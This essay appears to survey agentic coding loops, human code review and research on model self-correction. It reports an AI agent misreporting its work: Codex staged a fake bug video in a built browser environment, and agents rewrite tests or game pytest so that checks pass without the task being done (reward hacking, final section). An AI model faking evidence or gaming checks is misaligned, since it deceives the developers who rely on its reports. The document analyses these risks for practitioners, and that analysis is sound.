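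People may review the pull requests but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents and keeps revising until they all approve it, which Lopopolo describes as effectively a Ralph Wiggum loop. The team also lets most changes through with few blocking checks, reasoning that agents can correct a mistake quickly, while waiting would slow the work considerably. Lopopolo admits that this would be irresponsible in a project where changes arrive slowly.

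Codex also imitated whatever it found in the repository, including bad code. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up. They wrote their preferences down as rules, such as using a shared utility instead of writing a new one. Agents now scan the code regularly for violations and open small pull requests to fix them, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo does not know whether this will keep the architecture coherent over several years. Measurements of code quality in other projects are better evidence on this than one team's first five months.

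In her commentary *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at Thoughtworks, finds a more immediate gap. She observes that the measures all serve to keep the code maintainable, and that the account says little about how the team verifies that the software does what it should. Lopopolo does mention that Codex tests fixes by operating the application, and that it records one video of a bug and another of the repaired version. But an agent can fake a video, as Luu reports in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. Codex gave Luu a convincing one that appeared to show a commit breaking a feature. Luu tried to reproduce the fault by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage it.

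### Macedo's four groups of principles

Macedo sorts the design rules behind the fifty loops in the Loop Library into four groups. Most loops combine rules from more than one.

| Group | Main rules | Share of loops |
|---|---|---|
| Define done | Judge every attempt by the same fixed standard, require several successes in a row, and name the end states | 44% |
| Change one thing at a time | Record the starting point, fix the worst problem first, and keep a change only if nothing else got worse | 38% |
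| Earn trust in the result | Separate the maker from the approver, use held-out tests, and demand evidence for every claim | 40% |
| Sustain the work | Save progress and decisions in a file, list everything to be covered before starting, and ask a person before any irreversible action | 32% |

If the standard changes between attempts, nobody can tell whether the work has improved, and a single pass may be luck. If the agent changes five things at once and a test starts failing, it's unclear which edit to undo. Macedo also recommends confirming that the check fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code, because a test that has never failed may be unable to fail. The rule about memory carries a risk, because an agent that accumulates notes without sorting them can perform worse than one with no notes. Somebody or something therefore has to decide which lessons to keep.

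Anthropic's harnesses follow most of this advice: they use feature lists, work on one feature at a time, have a separate evaluator and keep progress files. OpenAI's team follows the third group more loosely, since Codex writes the product, the tests and most of the reviews. Macedo did not test whether loops that follow the principles do better. The supporting research covers self-correction, reward hacking and similar problems, mostly within an agent's own cycle of steps. Macedo acknowledges that extending it to whole loops is an argument by analogy.

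MewDesign, a small company that sells an AI design tool, has tried an especially strict version of the rules on trust and sustained work. *Loop Engineering: Version-Bound, Evidence-Gated Coordination for Production Coding Agents* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's five loops. One loop plans a change, and the others build it, review it, release it to a test environment and reconcile the records afterwards. The agents coordinate through records on GitHub and never message each other. Each has explicit limits, so the planning agent can't write code and the building agent can't widen the plan. A person approves the plan and the test release, and only people can release to customers.

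Each approval applies to one exact version of the code. In one case, a review led to a new commit after a person had approved the earlier version. The workflow cancelled the approval and disregarded the earlier test results, although all the tests had passed. This strictness can delay work. On another occasion, the system ignored a reply that contained the required approval phrase because the person had added other text, and the work waited two hours for a reply with only the phrase.

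The evidence from MewDesign is thin. Pang and colleagues found 50 records covering 26 work items, all created within three days. Five pull requests reached the stage before a test release; three went ahead and two stopped. The authors all work for the company, and its main system designer carried out the analysis. They present the study as showing that the method can work and do not claim that it makes anyone more productive.

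### What the company reports cannot establish

The larger reports have similar weaknesses. They show that small teams can build substantial software this way, which many developers would have doubted in 2024. But they don't show how often it works, because companies choose which projects to describe, and both Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models in question, a conflict of interest that Böckeler points out in OpenAI's case. Readers also can't know how many projects with equally careful harnesses failed.

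The reports also don't show that the structure caused the success. OpenAI's team had skilled engineers, a new codebase, easy access to Codex and no existing customers, and any of these might have mattered more than the linters. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results in other repositories without a similar effort. Böckeler doubts that the effort would always be worthwhile on older software, where new strict rules could produce more warnings than anyone can handle.

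The line and pull request counts are also poor measures of value. A million lines could mean a large product or a lot of duplication, and Lopopolo doesn't report the defect rate, total spending or how much of the merged code survived later cleanup. Without these figures, readers can't calculate the cost per accepted change.

Finally, the reports can't separate the effect of one part of a harness from that of another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that if a comparison adds a memory system but also changes the model, the prompt or the budget, the difference in results no longer measures the effect of the memory system. Anthropic's game-maker trial changed the planning, testing, division of work and budget together. Similar designs at other companies don't resolve this. According to Osmani, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also settled on separate agents for planning,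 working and judging after simpler arrangements failed, but reported that a surprising amount depended on the wording of its prompts.

### Testing added structure directly

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) compared three designs on 20 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite. The first was an ordinary coding agent. The second added an independent reviewer that could send the work back once. The third was LoopSkill itself, a full control system in which one agent coordinates, another writes the code and a third reviews it. Its State Gateway, a program that records progress, accepts a report only if it has the right identifiers for the task, the version and the exact set of edits. Each design had 30 minutes per task. Hidden tests then determined whether the code was correct, regardless of what the agents reported.

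| Design | Correct results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Agent with reviewer | 11 of 19 | 58% |
| Full control system | 7 of 19 | 37% |

On the tasks with valid results for both, the ordinary agent succeeded six times where the full system failed, and the full system never succeeded where the ordinary agent failed. The full system produced seven correct repairs, but none of its 19 scored runs completed its own procedure by reaching the final state that the Gateway would accept as finished.

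The recorded reasons were mostly clerical. In eight runs, the report or its description of the edits didn't match the required format or identifiers. Six failed while the system was setting up the task and registering who was doing what, three got stuck trying to recover a lost message, and two broke other rules of the procedure. Zhao and colleagues conclude that they had asked the language model to copy too many codes and field names exactly, which ordinary software could do without error. They would keep the strict checks but have software do this copying.

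This is the most direct test of heavy structure against a plain agent, and its result counts against heavy structure, but the evidence is weak. The researchers planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing some of the results, so they call it exploratory. The gap between the plain agent and the one with a reviewer is small enough to be chance. The plain agent could already solve most of the tasks, which left a reviewer little to add, and the tasks were too short to show the full system's value in recovering from interruptions over several days. The plain agent also had no outer loop, so the study doesn't compare structure with persistence. On the much longer projects that Li and colleagues used, the more developed harnesses did better.

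Such checks are also meant to stop people from accepting bad work, but Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how often each design would have let a wrong result through. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) argues for measuring this separately, because planning may help an agent complete a task while verification may reduce the number of wrong results that pass as complete. A team could reasonably accept a lower success rate in exchange for fewer hidden failures, but it would need to know both rates to decide.

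In at least one controlled test, lighter structure raised the score as much as heavier structure and took less time. *OneDayAgent* (2026) tested two parts of a harness, separately and together, on the same model, GLM-5.2. One part divided the task into smaller pieces and the other verified the result. Each raised the score by the same amount on its own, and the two together scored highest. Verification added 2.2 minutes to a task, while dividing the task added 10.6 minutes and about 60% more tool calls. The tasks were general office and research work rather than programming, so the exact figures may not carry over to code.

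## The case for a person reading every change

A third group of developers is happy for agents to write most of the code but wants a person to read each change before it enters the shared codebase. They expect readers to catch some errors that tests miss. They also argue that someone has to understand the software and answer for it, and that people keep both duties even when agents write the code. Osmani (2026) concludes in *Own the Outer Loop* that a person should make the final decision and be able to explain it, because an agent can merge a change under a policy but only people bear the consequences if the change is wrong.

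### What a developer owes colleagues

Willison argues in *Anti-patterns* that developers should not open pull requests with code they haven't reviewed, because doing so is unfair to other people. Somebody has to find out whether an agent's code works, and a developer who skips this is "delegating the actual work to other people". Those people could have prompted an agent themselves, so the developer has added nothing.

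Willison asks for four things in a pull request. The developer should be confident that the code works. The change should be small enough to review easily, and agents make it easy to split a large one. The developer should explain the larger goal and link to any relevant issue or specification. The developer should also check the description as carefully as the code, because agents write convincing descriptions. Willison also recommends including evidence of this work, such as notes on manual testing or a video of the feature working. Luu's experience with a staged video suggests that developers should record such evidence themselves.

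Under this rule, the nightly repair job should leave its work as a draft for the job's owner to read before anyone else has to. Greiler observes in *From Peer Review to Self-Review* that the first detailed review is already moving from colleagues to the developer who directed the agent. That developer may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task, so a colleague's review is still useful.

McQuaid (2026) would allow an exception among coworkers, who can sometimes explain how they tested a one-time script and why it needs no review. The database project SQLite accepts no agent-written code, according to its instructions, which Willison (2026) quotes. SQLite's developers may read an outsider's pull request as a proof of concept, but they then rewrite the change themselves.

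### Comprehension debt and cognitive surrender

Osmani's first warning is about comprehension debt, his term for the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone understands. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) argues that code review used to limit this gap. Senior engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it, and reading it taught them how the system was changing. With an agent, a junior engineer can now produce code faster than a senior one can review it. The gap is easy to miss because the code looks tidy and the tests pass.

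Osmani gives a small example in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026). Claude had built a feature for marking favourites, and Osmani merged it after the tests passed and it seemed fine in the browser. A few days later, he wanted to change what happened when a user tapped the icon and found that he couldn't explain how the feature worked.

Osmani relies heavily on tests but doesn't think they can replace understanding, because nobody writes a test for behaviour they haven't thought about, such as items turning transparent when a user drags them. An agent may also rewrite hundreds of tests to match its new code, and passing those tests doesn't show that the rewriting was justified. Reading only the specification also leaves behaviour unchecked. Two engineers working from the same specification will handle errors and unusual cases differently, and a specification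 that settled every such choice would be more or less the program itself.

This is a good reason to look beyond the automated checks but a weaker reason to read every line, because a person would probably notice the transparent items sooner by using the program than by reading its code.

The second warning is about cognitive surrender, a term Osmani takes from the researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in *Cognitive Surrender* (2026). People who surrender form no view of their own, so they have nothing to compare the machine's answer with, whereas someone using a calculator still judges whether the result is sensible. Osmani describes a developer who skims a 600-line pull request, sees reasonable names and passing tests, and approves it. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants accepted the AI's answer in 73% of the trials in which it was wrong, and having the AI made them more confident.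 The experiments tested reasoning in general, so the rate among developers reviewing code could be quite different.

Surrender adds to comprehension debt, which makes further surrender more likely, because a developer who never understood the code must learn it before they can judge a change to it. Requiring someone to approve every change is not enough, since approval can itself be surrender. Osmani suggests writing down what a good answer would look like before seeing the agent's, keeping changes closer to 50 lines than 600, and stopping the agent when its user is too tired to evaluate the work.

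Osmani has also come close to ignoring this advice. He once had an agent study competing products and draft changes to fill the gaps it found. He read the research but not the code, and nearly published the changes. "I was close to delegating the judgment as well," he recalls. When he looked properly, he found that the changes would have made the product more complicated for little benefit.

### What a team can lose

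*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) is about teams rather than individuals. By the eighth week of a course Storey taught, one student team could hardly change its product without breaking it. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found a more serious problem. Nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

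Storey distinguishes cognitive debt from intent debt. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding. No member has to understand the whole system, but together they must know enough to change it safely. Intent debt is the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons, and it affects agents as well as people. Lulla and colleagues describe comprehension debt as the individual counterpart of cognitive debt, although Osmani sometimes uses the two terms interchangeably.

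To help separate the four ideas, suppose the nightly job fixes a failing payment test by making the program wait 30 seconds for the bank instead of 10.

| Problem | How it would appear |
|---|---|
| Cognitive surrender | A developer sees passing tests and approves the change without considering whether 30 seconds is sensible |
| Comprehension debt | A month later, the same developer can't explain how the program handles a slow bank |
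| Cognitive debt | The colleagues who handle refunds still assume a 10-second limit, and nobody notices the disagreement |
| Intent debt | No document records that the limit was 10 seconds because the bank cancels requests after 15 |

Careful reading would help with the first two problems, and with the third if several people did it. It would do little about the fourth, because a reader could understand the new code perfectly and still not know about the bank's rule. Storey recommends recording the reasons for a decision when the team makes it, because they can be impossible to recover later. She also recommends rebuilding shared understanding through human code review and sessions in which developers explain code they did not write.

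The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted by Willison (2026), makes a similar point about review. He concedes that much of the slowness of the old process was waste, but says that some of it was how two people found out whether they still agreed about the system. "This friction synchronizes people," he writes. A developer who reads only their own agent's output does not get this benefit.

Without that friction, a codebase can deteriorate before anyone notices. Mario Zechner, another programmer whom Willison quotes with approval, warns that a group of agents can pile up small mistakes faster than people can correct them. Ronacher's essay *The Coming Loop* describes one way this happens. If an agent adds a small safeguard on every pass, the program looks sturdier but becomes harder to understand. Ronacher also says loops already work "astonishingly well" for some tasks, such as porting code.

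*Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) describes a larger trial by Dex Horthy, who helped run the hackathon loops. Horthy ran a fully automated system for about four months, during which nobody looked at the code. It ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to pin down. This is only one case, reported second-hand, but Horthy had good reason to want the system to succeed.

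### What practitioners told Orosz

In July 2026, Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, asked developers what loop engineering meant to them. According to Lulla and colleagues, he drew on roughly 210 replies and found that most of the concrete examples were scheduled jobs or event triggers. Developers have long used both, and some dismissed a loop as "a renamed cron job" (cron is the standard Unix tool for scheduling commands). Orosz thought the built-in `/loop` and `/goal` commands had already made loop engineering "as good as obsolete" outside AI infrastructure.

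One commenter agreed that the scheduling was old but argued that agents need guardrails because they may act differently each time, while an ordinary script follows the same instructions every night. Another said that a scheduled agent becomes a loop only when the result of one attempt feeds into the next, which is also Macedo's criterion. On either account, there is something new to design.

Cost was another complaint. Some developers suspected that AI companies were promoting loops because they use so many tokens. Orosz discusses this concern under the heading "tokenmaxxing". NineTwoThree's *The Slot Machine That Codes* quotes him as saying that loops suit people with "unlimited AI token budgets" or people who feel that prompting holds them back. Other developers had tried loops and found they didn't help.

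Commenters said that nightly agents can open more pull requests than a team can read, and that tired reviewers become a "rubber stamp". One thought that loops stay in use only where somebody is already paid to review the output. The commenters chose to answer a post, so their replies can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. But they do identify a weakness in the policy of reading every change. Unless the team also limits how much its agents produce, the policy can lead reviewers to approve changes without scrutiny, which it is supposed to prevent.

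### Choosing what to read

Osmani doesn't read every change. In June he wrote that his product would suffer if he stopped reviewing the code. By August he thought it unrealistic for people to read everything agents produce, and wanted them to focus on the riskiest parts. In *Agentic Code Quality*, Osmani (2026) says he still reviews code but deliberately chooses where to rely on automatic constraints instead.

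Osmani's rule is to give a loop only as much autonomy as people can easily and reliably verify. Its changes may go unread if the check is quick, easy and hard to fake. A person should read the change if a mistake would be serious and only a person would catch it, as with login, billing or an interface that customers' software depends on. Osmani would also move some of the reading earlier, so that a person reviews a 200-line plan before the agent starts instead of 2,000 lines of code afterwards.

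The rule is sensible but harder to apply than it sounds. Osmani (2026) says in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that a rewrite of payment software with strong tests and an easy way to undo it can justify more autonomy than automated documentation with no reliable source to check against. But he also lists billing as code that a person should read. The two pieces of advice are consistent only if a developer can tell whether the tests would catch the expensive mistakes, and his point about unimagined behaviour suggests that this is difficult. A reader of his newsletter also objects that the rule applies to one loop at a time, while all of a team's loops share its capacity for review. Ten loops that each need half an hour of reading would take five hours of somebody's day.

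Others think people should judge results instead of code. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* treats code as an intermediate product and argues that people should decide what outcome they want and improve the process that produces it, without inspecting every piece of output. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes a team at the security company StrongDM that has gone further. Its agents work from specifications and test scenarios, and no human reviews the code.

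Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can serve every stated goal of code review more cheaply, and that requiring people to review agents' code is a dead end. The argument is strongest for finding defects and less convincing for shared understanding, because an agent can explain a change but a person still needs time to understand it.

Some critics accept that understanding is declining but do not consider it a serious loss. Phoenix (2026), in *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable*, wants to make understanding easy to regenerate when somebody needs it. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, compares the debt to financial leverage, which a company may take on deliberately to move faster. Both replies are reasonable for code that an agent can explain from the text alone, but they do not solve intent debt. An agent asked about the payment program could describe the 30-second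 wait but not recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

The best policy also depends on who is building what. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that someone working alone on a program that nobody uses yet faces a different problem from a team maintaining decade-old software. Volkov (2026), in *The Z/L Continuum*, places Zechner's careful reading at one end of a scale and Lopopolo's reliance on agents at the other, and recommends choosing a position for each task.

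### Where this view departs from the other two

Supporters of all three approaches want tests, small tasks and written specifications, but they disagree about what should happen once a change passes its checks. In Huntley's loop, the agent commits the change, and a person may discard it later. In OpenAI's project, other agents must approve it, and human review is optional. Under the view described here, the change waits until a person has read it and can explain it. The project can therefore move only as fast as people can read the changes, a limit both of the other approaches try to avoid.

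They also disagree about what counts as a failure. A product might work well for a year although nobody on the team can explain its code. Huntley would not be troubled, because he expects future agents to maintain it. Lopopolo's approach could also work in this case, if the documents and automatic rules were good enough for agents to continue the work. Osmani and Storey would say the team is already in trouble, because it can no longer judge whether the next change is safe. They are right if agents sometimes fail at maintenance in ways that only a person who knows the system can fix, as seems to have happened to Horthy.

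## Can an agent find and fix its own mistakes?

All three approaches leave some repair work to the agent. In Huntley's loop, later passes correct earlier mistakes. Anthropic's harness sends a failed sprint back to the generator. A developer who reads every change still wants the agent to fix the obvious faults before the review. How well this works depends mostly on what new information the agent gets between attempts.

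### Three situations that look alike

Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more, and a model writes this function.

```
def price(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The model's code gives no discount on an order of exactly $100, because it uses `>` instead of `>=`. There are three ways someone could ask the model to correct its work.

| Situation | What the model receives | What is new |
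|---|---|---|
| Rereading | "Check your answer and correct any mistakes" | Nothing |
| Evidence | A test report: `price(100)` returned 100, expected 90 | An input that fails and the right result |
| Verdict | "That is wrong, try again", from someone who knows the answer | The fact that there is a mistake |

Researchers call rereading "intrinsic self-correction". The model has to decide for itself whether anything is wrong, so it may leave the bug in place or break a correct line. If someone instead tells the model when its answer is wrong and says nothing when it is right, the model never gets a chance to spoil a correct answer. In an experiment, this kind of verdict can produce large gains that would disappear in practice, because someone who already had the answers wouldn't need the model. Programming is a partial exception, since a good test suite can supply both a verdict and evidence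 of what failed before anyone has written the correct program.

### The early gains and their causes

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, with its earlier versions and criticisms in the prompt. Scores on seven tasks rose by about 20 points on average. The share of programs that GPT-4 made faster rose from 27% to 36%, but its score on school maths problems only moved from 92.9% to 93.1%, because models rarely noticed their errors in maths. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the maths problems. The maths gain rose to five points or more when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

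*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the other design, added a memory. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads its last few notes before trying again. This agent solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. It ran unit tests it had written itself, so it had some evidence to work from. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the researchers compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it was right.

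*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much outside verdicts on whether an answer is correct contribute to self-correction. The models answered a question, criticised their answer and answered again. In one version of the experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop. In the other, the models decided for themselves whether to keep their answers.

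| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds of rereading | With verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without feedback on whether answers were correct, every score fell. GPT-3.5 usually kept its maths answers, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. The commonsense test was multiple choice, and its wrong options often looked plausible. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to reconsider pushed it towards one of them.

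Huang and colleagues also found a problem with a Self-Refine task in which the model had to write a sentence using a long list of given words. Self-correction had raised the score from 44% to 67%, but the feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, a single attempt scored 82%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75%. A developer can make the same mistake with a coding agent by crediting self-correction for a gain that a clearer request would have produced on the first attempt.

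*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the conflicting results and found no study that, under fair conditions, showed a model improving its answers to general tasks just by being prompted to criticize them. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code. It also worked after fine-tuning (further training), though many of these projects needed more than 100,000 examples, and on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For instance, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check one name at a time. The survey concludes that models are fairly good at repairing errors once they have reliable feedback, and that producing this feedback is the difficult part.

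### Repairing code or starting again

Each repair costs money that could have paid for a fresh attempt. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared the two on Python problems that came with tests. For a repair, the model saw the test failure, explained what had gone wrong and rewrote the program. For fresh attempts, the model generated the same total number of programs independently, and the researchers checked whether any passed.

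The results depended on how the budget was split between first attempts and repairs. On the harder problems, GPT-4 did about 5% better with ten first attempts and one repair of each than with 20 fresh attempts. With two first attempts and ten repairs of each, it did about 3% worse than with 22 fresh attempts. This is probably because repairs succeed more often when the program is already nearly right, and ten first attempts are more likely than two to include such a program.

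Better explanations also helped. When human programmers rather than GPT-4 explained the failures, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33% to 53%. This somewhat supports keeping people involved, although these people diagnosed failures and did not approve finished changes.

Fresh attempts probably compare better with repairs on these short puzzles than they would on real projects. An agent that starts again on a large codebase has to reread much of it, and nobody would restart vjeux's four-week port to fix one mismatched battle. Fresh attempts also need a check as much as repairs do, because without one nobody knows which of the 20 programs to keep.

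### What has changed with newer models

The models in these studies are now several generations old. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models reread their answers with no new evidence. Some were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Rereading lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Scores fell for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on school maths.

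Whether a model gains depends partly on how good it was to begin with, as Zhang shows with a simple formula:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × repair rate) − (share right at first × damage rate)

The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. Suppose a model repairs 40% of its wrong answers and damages 5% of its right ones. If 50 of its 100 answers are right at first, it repairs 20 and damages two or three. If 95 are right at first, it repairs only two and damages about five. A model that already does well therefore needs a very low damage rate to benefit from rereading at all. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which got 1,220 of 1,319 maths problems right at first, repaired 27 answers and damaged 31. (About half of its first attempts ran out of space to reason, so it might do better with a higher limit.)

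Some gains are large. Llama-3.1-8B's maths score rose from 17% to 43%, even though the model turned 19% of its right answers into wrong ones. But 17% is surprisingly low for this model on school maths, so a poor first attempt may explain much of the improvement, as it did in the word-list task.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best evidence for rereading. The study tried 11 correction methods on several models, and one of them, Self-Refine, raised the average score on all six tests where it was used. The biggest gain was 22 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. However, the average first score on GPQA was 18.6%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among its usual four options, so the first attempts may have had some other problem. Each test also had only about 100 questions. Outside information clearly helped another method,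 Reflexion, which lowered the average school maths score by 19 points without external tools but raised it by three with them.

Reasoning models generally gained less in this study, though one, QwQ, improved on most tests. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained to verify its reasoning as it answers, stayed close to its first scores. Zhang also cites two projects that used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results, to teach models to verify and correct their own answers. If training makes checking part of the first answer, asking the model to check again adds less and may even do harm. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that longer self-correction goes with lower accuracy in small models, including reasoning models.

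The task matters too, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues, and so does the wording of the request. Zhang tested five wordings with 11 models on the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and forceful instructions to switch answers added more errors than corrections.

The title of the paper by Huang and colleagues is therefore too strong today, because many newer models improve some of their answers by rereading them. But a model that rereads its work still has trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so the paper's explanation has held up better than its title.

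### How repair fades over successive attempts

Coding agents usually do get evidence from error messages and test results, but each attempt tends to achieve less than the one before. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) gave 18 models a first attempt and up to five repairs on HumanEval. They model the effectiveness of attempt *t* as E(t) = E₀e^(−λt), where E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decline. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, so its effectiveness halved about every 1.5 attempts. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

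The gains from repeated debugging attempts inevitably decline somewhat, because a model fixes the easy faults first and the harder ones remain. In *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*, Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025) use this to explain why GPT-4 gained almost nothing by its third attempt, while a much smaller Qwen model was still gaining at its fifth.

Failed attempts also seem to make later ones less likely to succeed. Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation partway through and restarted from the original problem, without allowing any extra attempts. Llama 3.1 8B then solved 82% of the problems instead of 73%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 92% instead of 84%. Models that already scored above 90% changed by about three percentage points at most. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the restart points using results from the same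 problems.

HumanEval is also too easy to show how current agents behave. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, solved every problem within about two attempts. Fresh sessions added little on EdgeBench's much longer tasks. However, that test used a Ralph loop that kept the code from earlier sessions, whereas Adnan and Kuhn discarded it.

### Tests that the agent writes itself

Many projects don't have a test for the bug at hand, so the agent writes one. That test is useful evidence only if it is right. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) had four models repair their programs twice, using either the benchmark's own tests or ten tests the model had written from the problem description. These are the results on a stricter version of HumanEval.

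| Model | First attempt | Repairs with benchmark tests | Repairs with own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

The models were good at choosing inputs but worse at predicting the right outputs. GPT-4o got about 90% of its expected outputs right, but with ten tests per problem, only 59% of its test suites were entirely correct, compared with 45% of Qwen's. A wrong test can fail a correct program, and the model may then break the program to make it pass. All four models did less damage when they learned only that a test had failed, without seeing the expected output.

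As with rereading, the benefit of testing depends on how many programs are already right. On easy problems most are, so a failed test is often a false alarm. On harder competition problems, more of the failures are real, and GPT-4o's score rose from 46% to 48% when it used its own tests. The other three models still got worse. Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried showing the models the values of variables as the program ran, without expected outputs to compare them with. After two rounds, all four models improved slightly on the competition problems.

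Newer agents seem to use tests in a similar way. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Five of the models regularly wrote test files, and for all five, these files contained more lines that print a value than lines that check one. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 lines that print and five that check. Writing more tests was not associated with solving more tasks. GPT-5.2 created test files for only 2% of the tasks and solved 72%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 98% and solved 63%.

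These are different models, so Chen, Peng and colleagues also changed the instructions given to the same model. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it still solved 359 tasks, having gained 27 and lost 27 others, and it produced 20% more output text. When they told Kimi not to write tests, it read about half as much text and solved 13 fewer tasks. None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with a loss of up to six percentage points for Kimi. The study therefore shows that extra test files often bring little benefit for the extra text they require. It doesn't show that agents can do without testing, because they could still run the project's existing tests and make quick checks of their own.

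### Why a new test should fail first

Macedo advises checking that a new test fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code, which guards against several of these problems. Here are four tests that an agent might write for the discount function.

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `price(200)` should be 180 | Passes | Passes | The test doesn't touch the bug |
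| `price(100)` should be 100 | Passes | Fails | The test repeats the original mistake |
| `prise(100)` should be 90 | Fails | Fails | The test has a fault of its own, here a misspelled name |
| `price(100)` should be 90 | Fails | Passes | The test detects the bug, and the change fixes it |

An agent that runs its tests only after the fix can't tell whether a new test detects the bug, because a test that doesn't would pass too. A harness can check this automatically by running the new test on the previous version of the code, where it should fail. The nightly repair job already has this failing result, since each task begins with a failing test.

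The comparison can't show that the expected result is right. Suppose the function had been correct from the start, with `>=`, but the agent thought the discount applied only above $100. It could write a test that expects `price(100)` to be 100, watch it fail, and change the code to `>`. The test would then pass, but the agent would have introduced a bug. The expected result should therefore come from something other than the agent's own reading of the code, such as the specification, a customer's bug report or the program being replaced. The case for the fail-first rule is logical, since none of these experiments measured its effect. An agent may also make a good test pass without fixing the bug.

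### New information on every pass

When a model rereads its code, it has the same request and code, and often the same misunderstanding. It may catch a slip, but it has no new evidence that a suspicious line is wrong or that a plausible one is right. A failed test or an error message can provide that evidence. A passing check is also a signal for the agent to stop, which protects correct work from further changes.

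Every pass should therefore give the model new information, such as an error message, a logged value, the output of the original program, a document it hadn't read or a person's explanation. Asking it to look again more carefully gives it no new information.

The corresponding failure is letting a model retry without limit when its own judgment is the only check on its work. Macedo describes this as "an agent agreeing with itself." The loop may stop at once with the bug still there, because the model finds no error, or keep editing and make the code worse. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, Llama 2's maths score fell from 62% to 43.5% after one round of reviewing its own answers and to 36.5% after two.

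Zhang's formula suggests that if the repair and damage rates stayed the same on every pass, accuracy would approach the repair rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With a repair rate of 40% and a damage rate of 5%, that is 89%, so a model that began at 95% would get worse with every pass. A retry limit would control the cost of such a loop, but it would not make any pass more informative.

It is unclear when a current coding agent should repair its work and when it should start again. To settle this, researchers would need to repeat the comparison by Olausson and colleagues on large codebases, with equal spending on continued repair, fresh attempts and a mixture of the two. They would need to try each method both with the project's tests and with only the agent's own, and score the results with held-out tests. They would also need to run each task several times and count how often a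 repair breaks correct code. If continued repair won even with only the agent's own tests, the older warnings about those tests would no longer apply to current agents.

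## Do agents do the task or only pass the check?

Developers often assume that an agent cannot fool a test runner, because flattery does not affect the results and the same code gets the same result every time. Huntley's loop relies most heavily on this assumption, because the agent commits its work as soon as the tests pass.

The claim is partly right, since no explanation will turn a failing test into a passing one. But a test shows only that certain inputs produced certain outputs, and an agent can produce those outputs without doing the task. The code under test can also interfere with the test. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) points out that pytest, a popular test runner for Python, executes the agent's code and loads files the agent has written.

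### How training can reward the wrong thing

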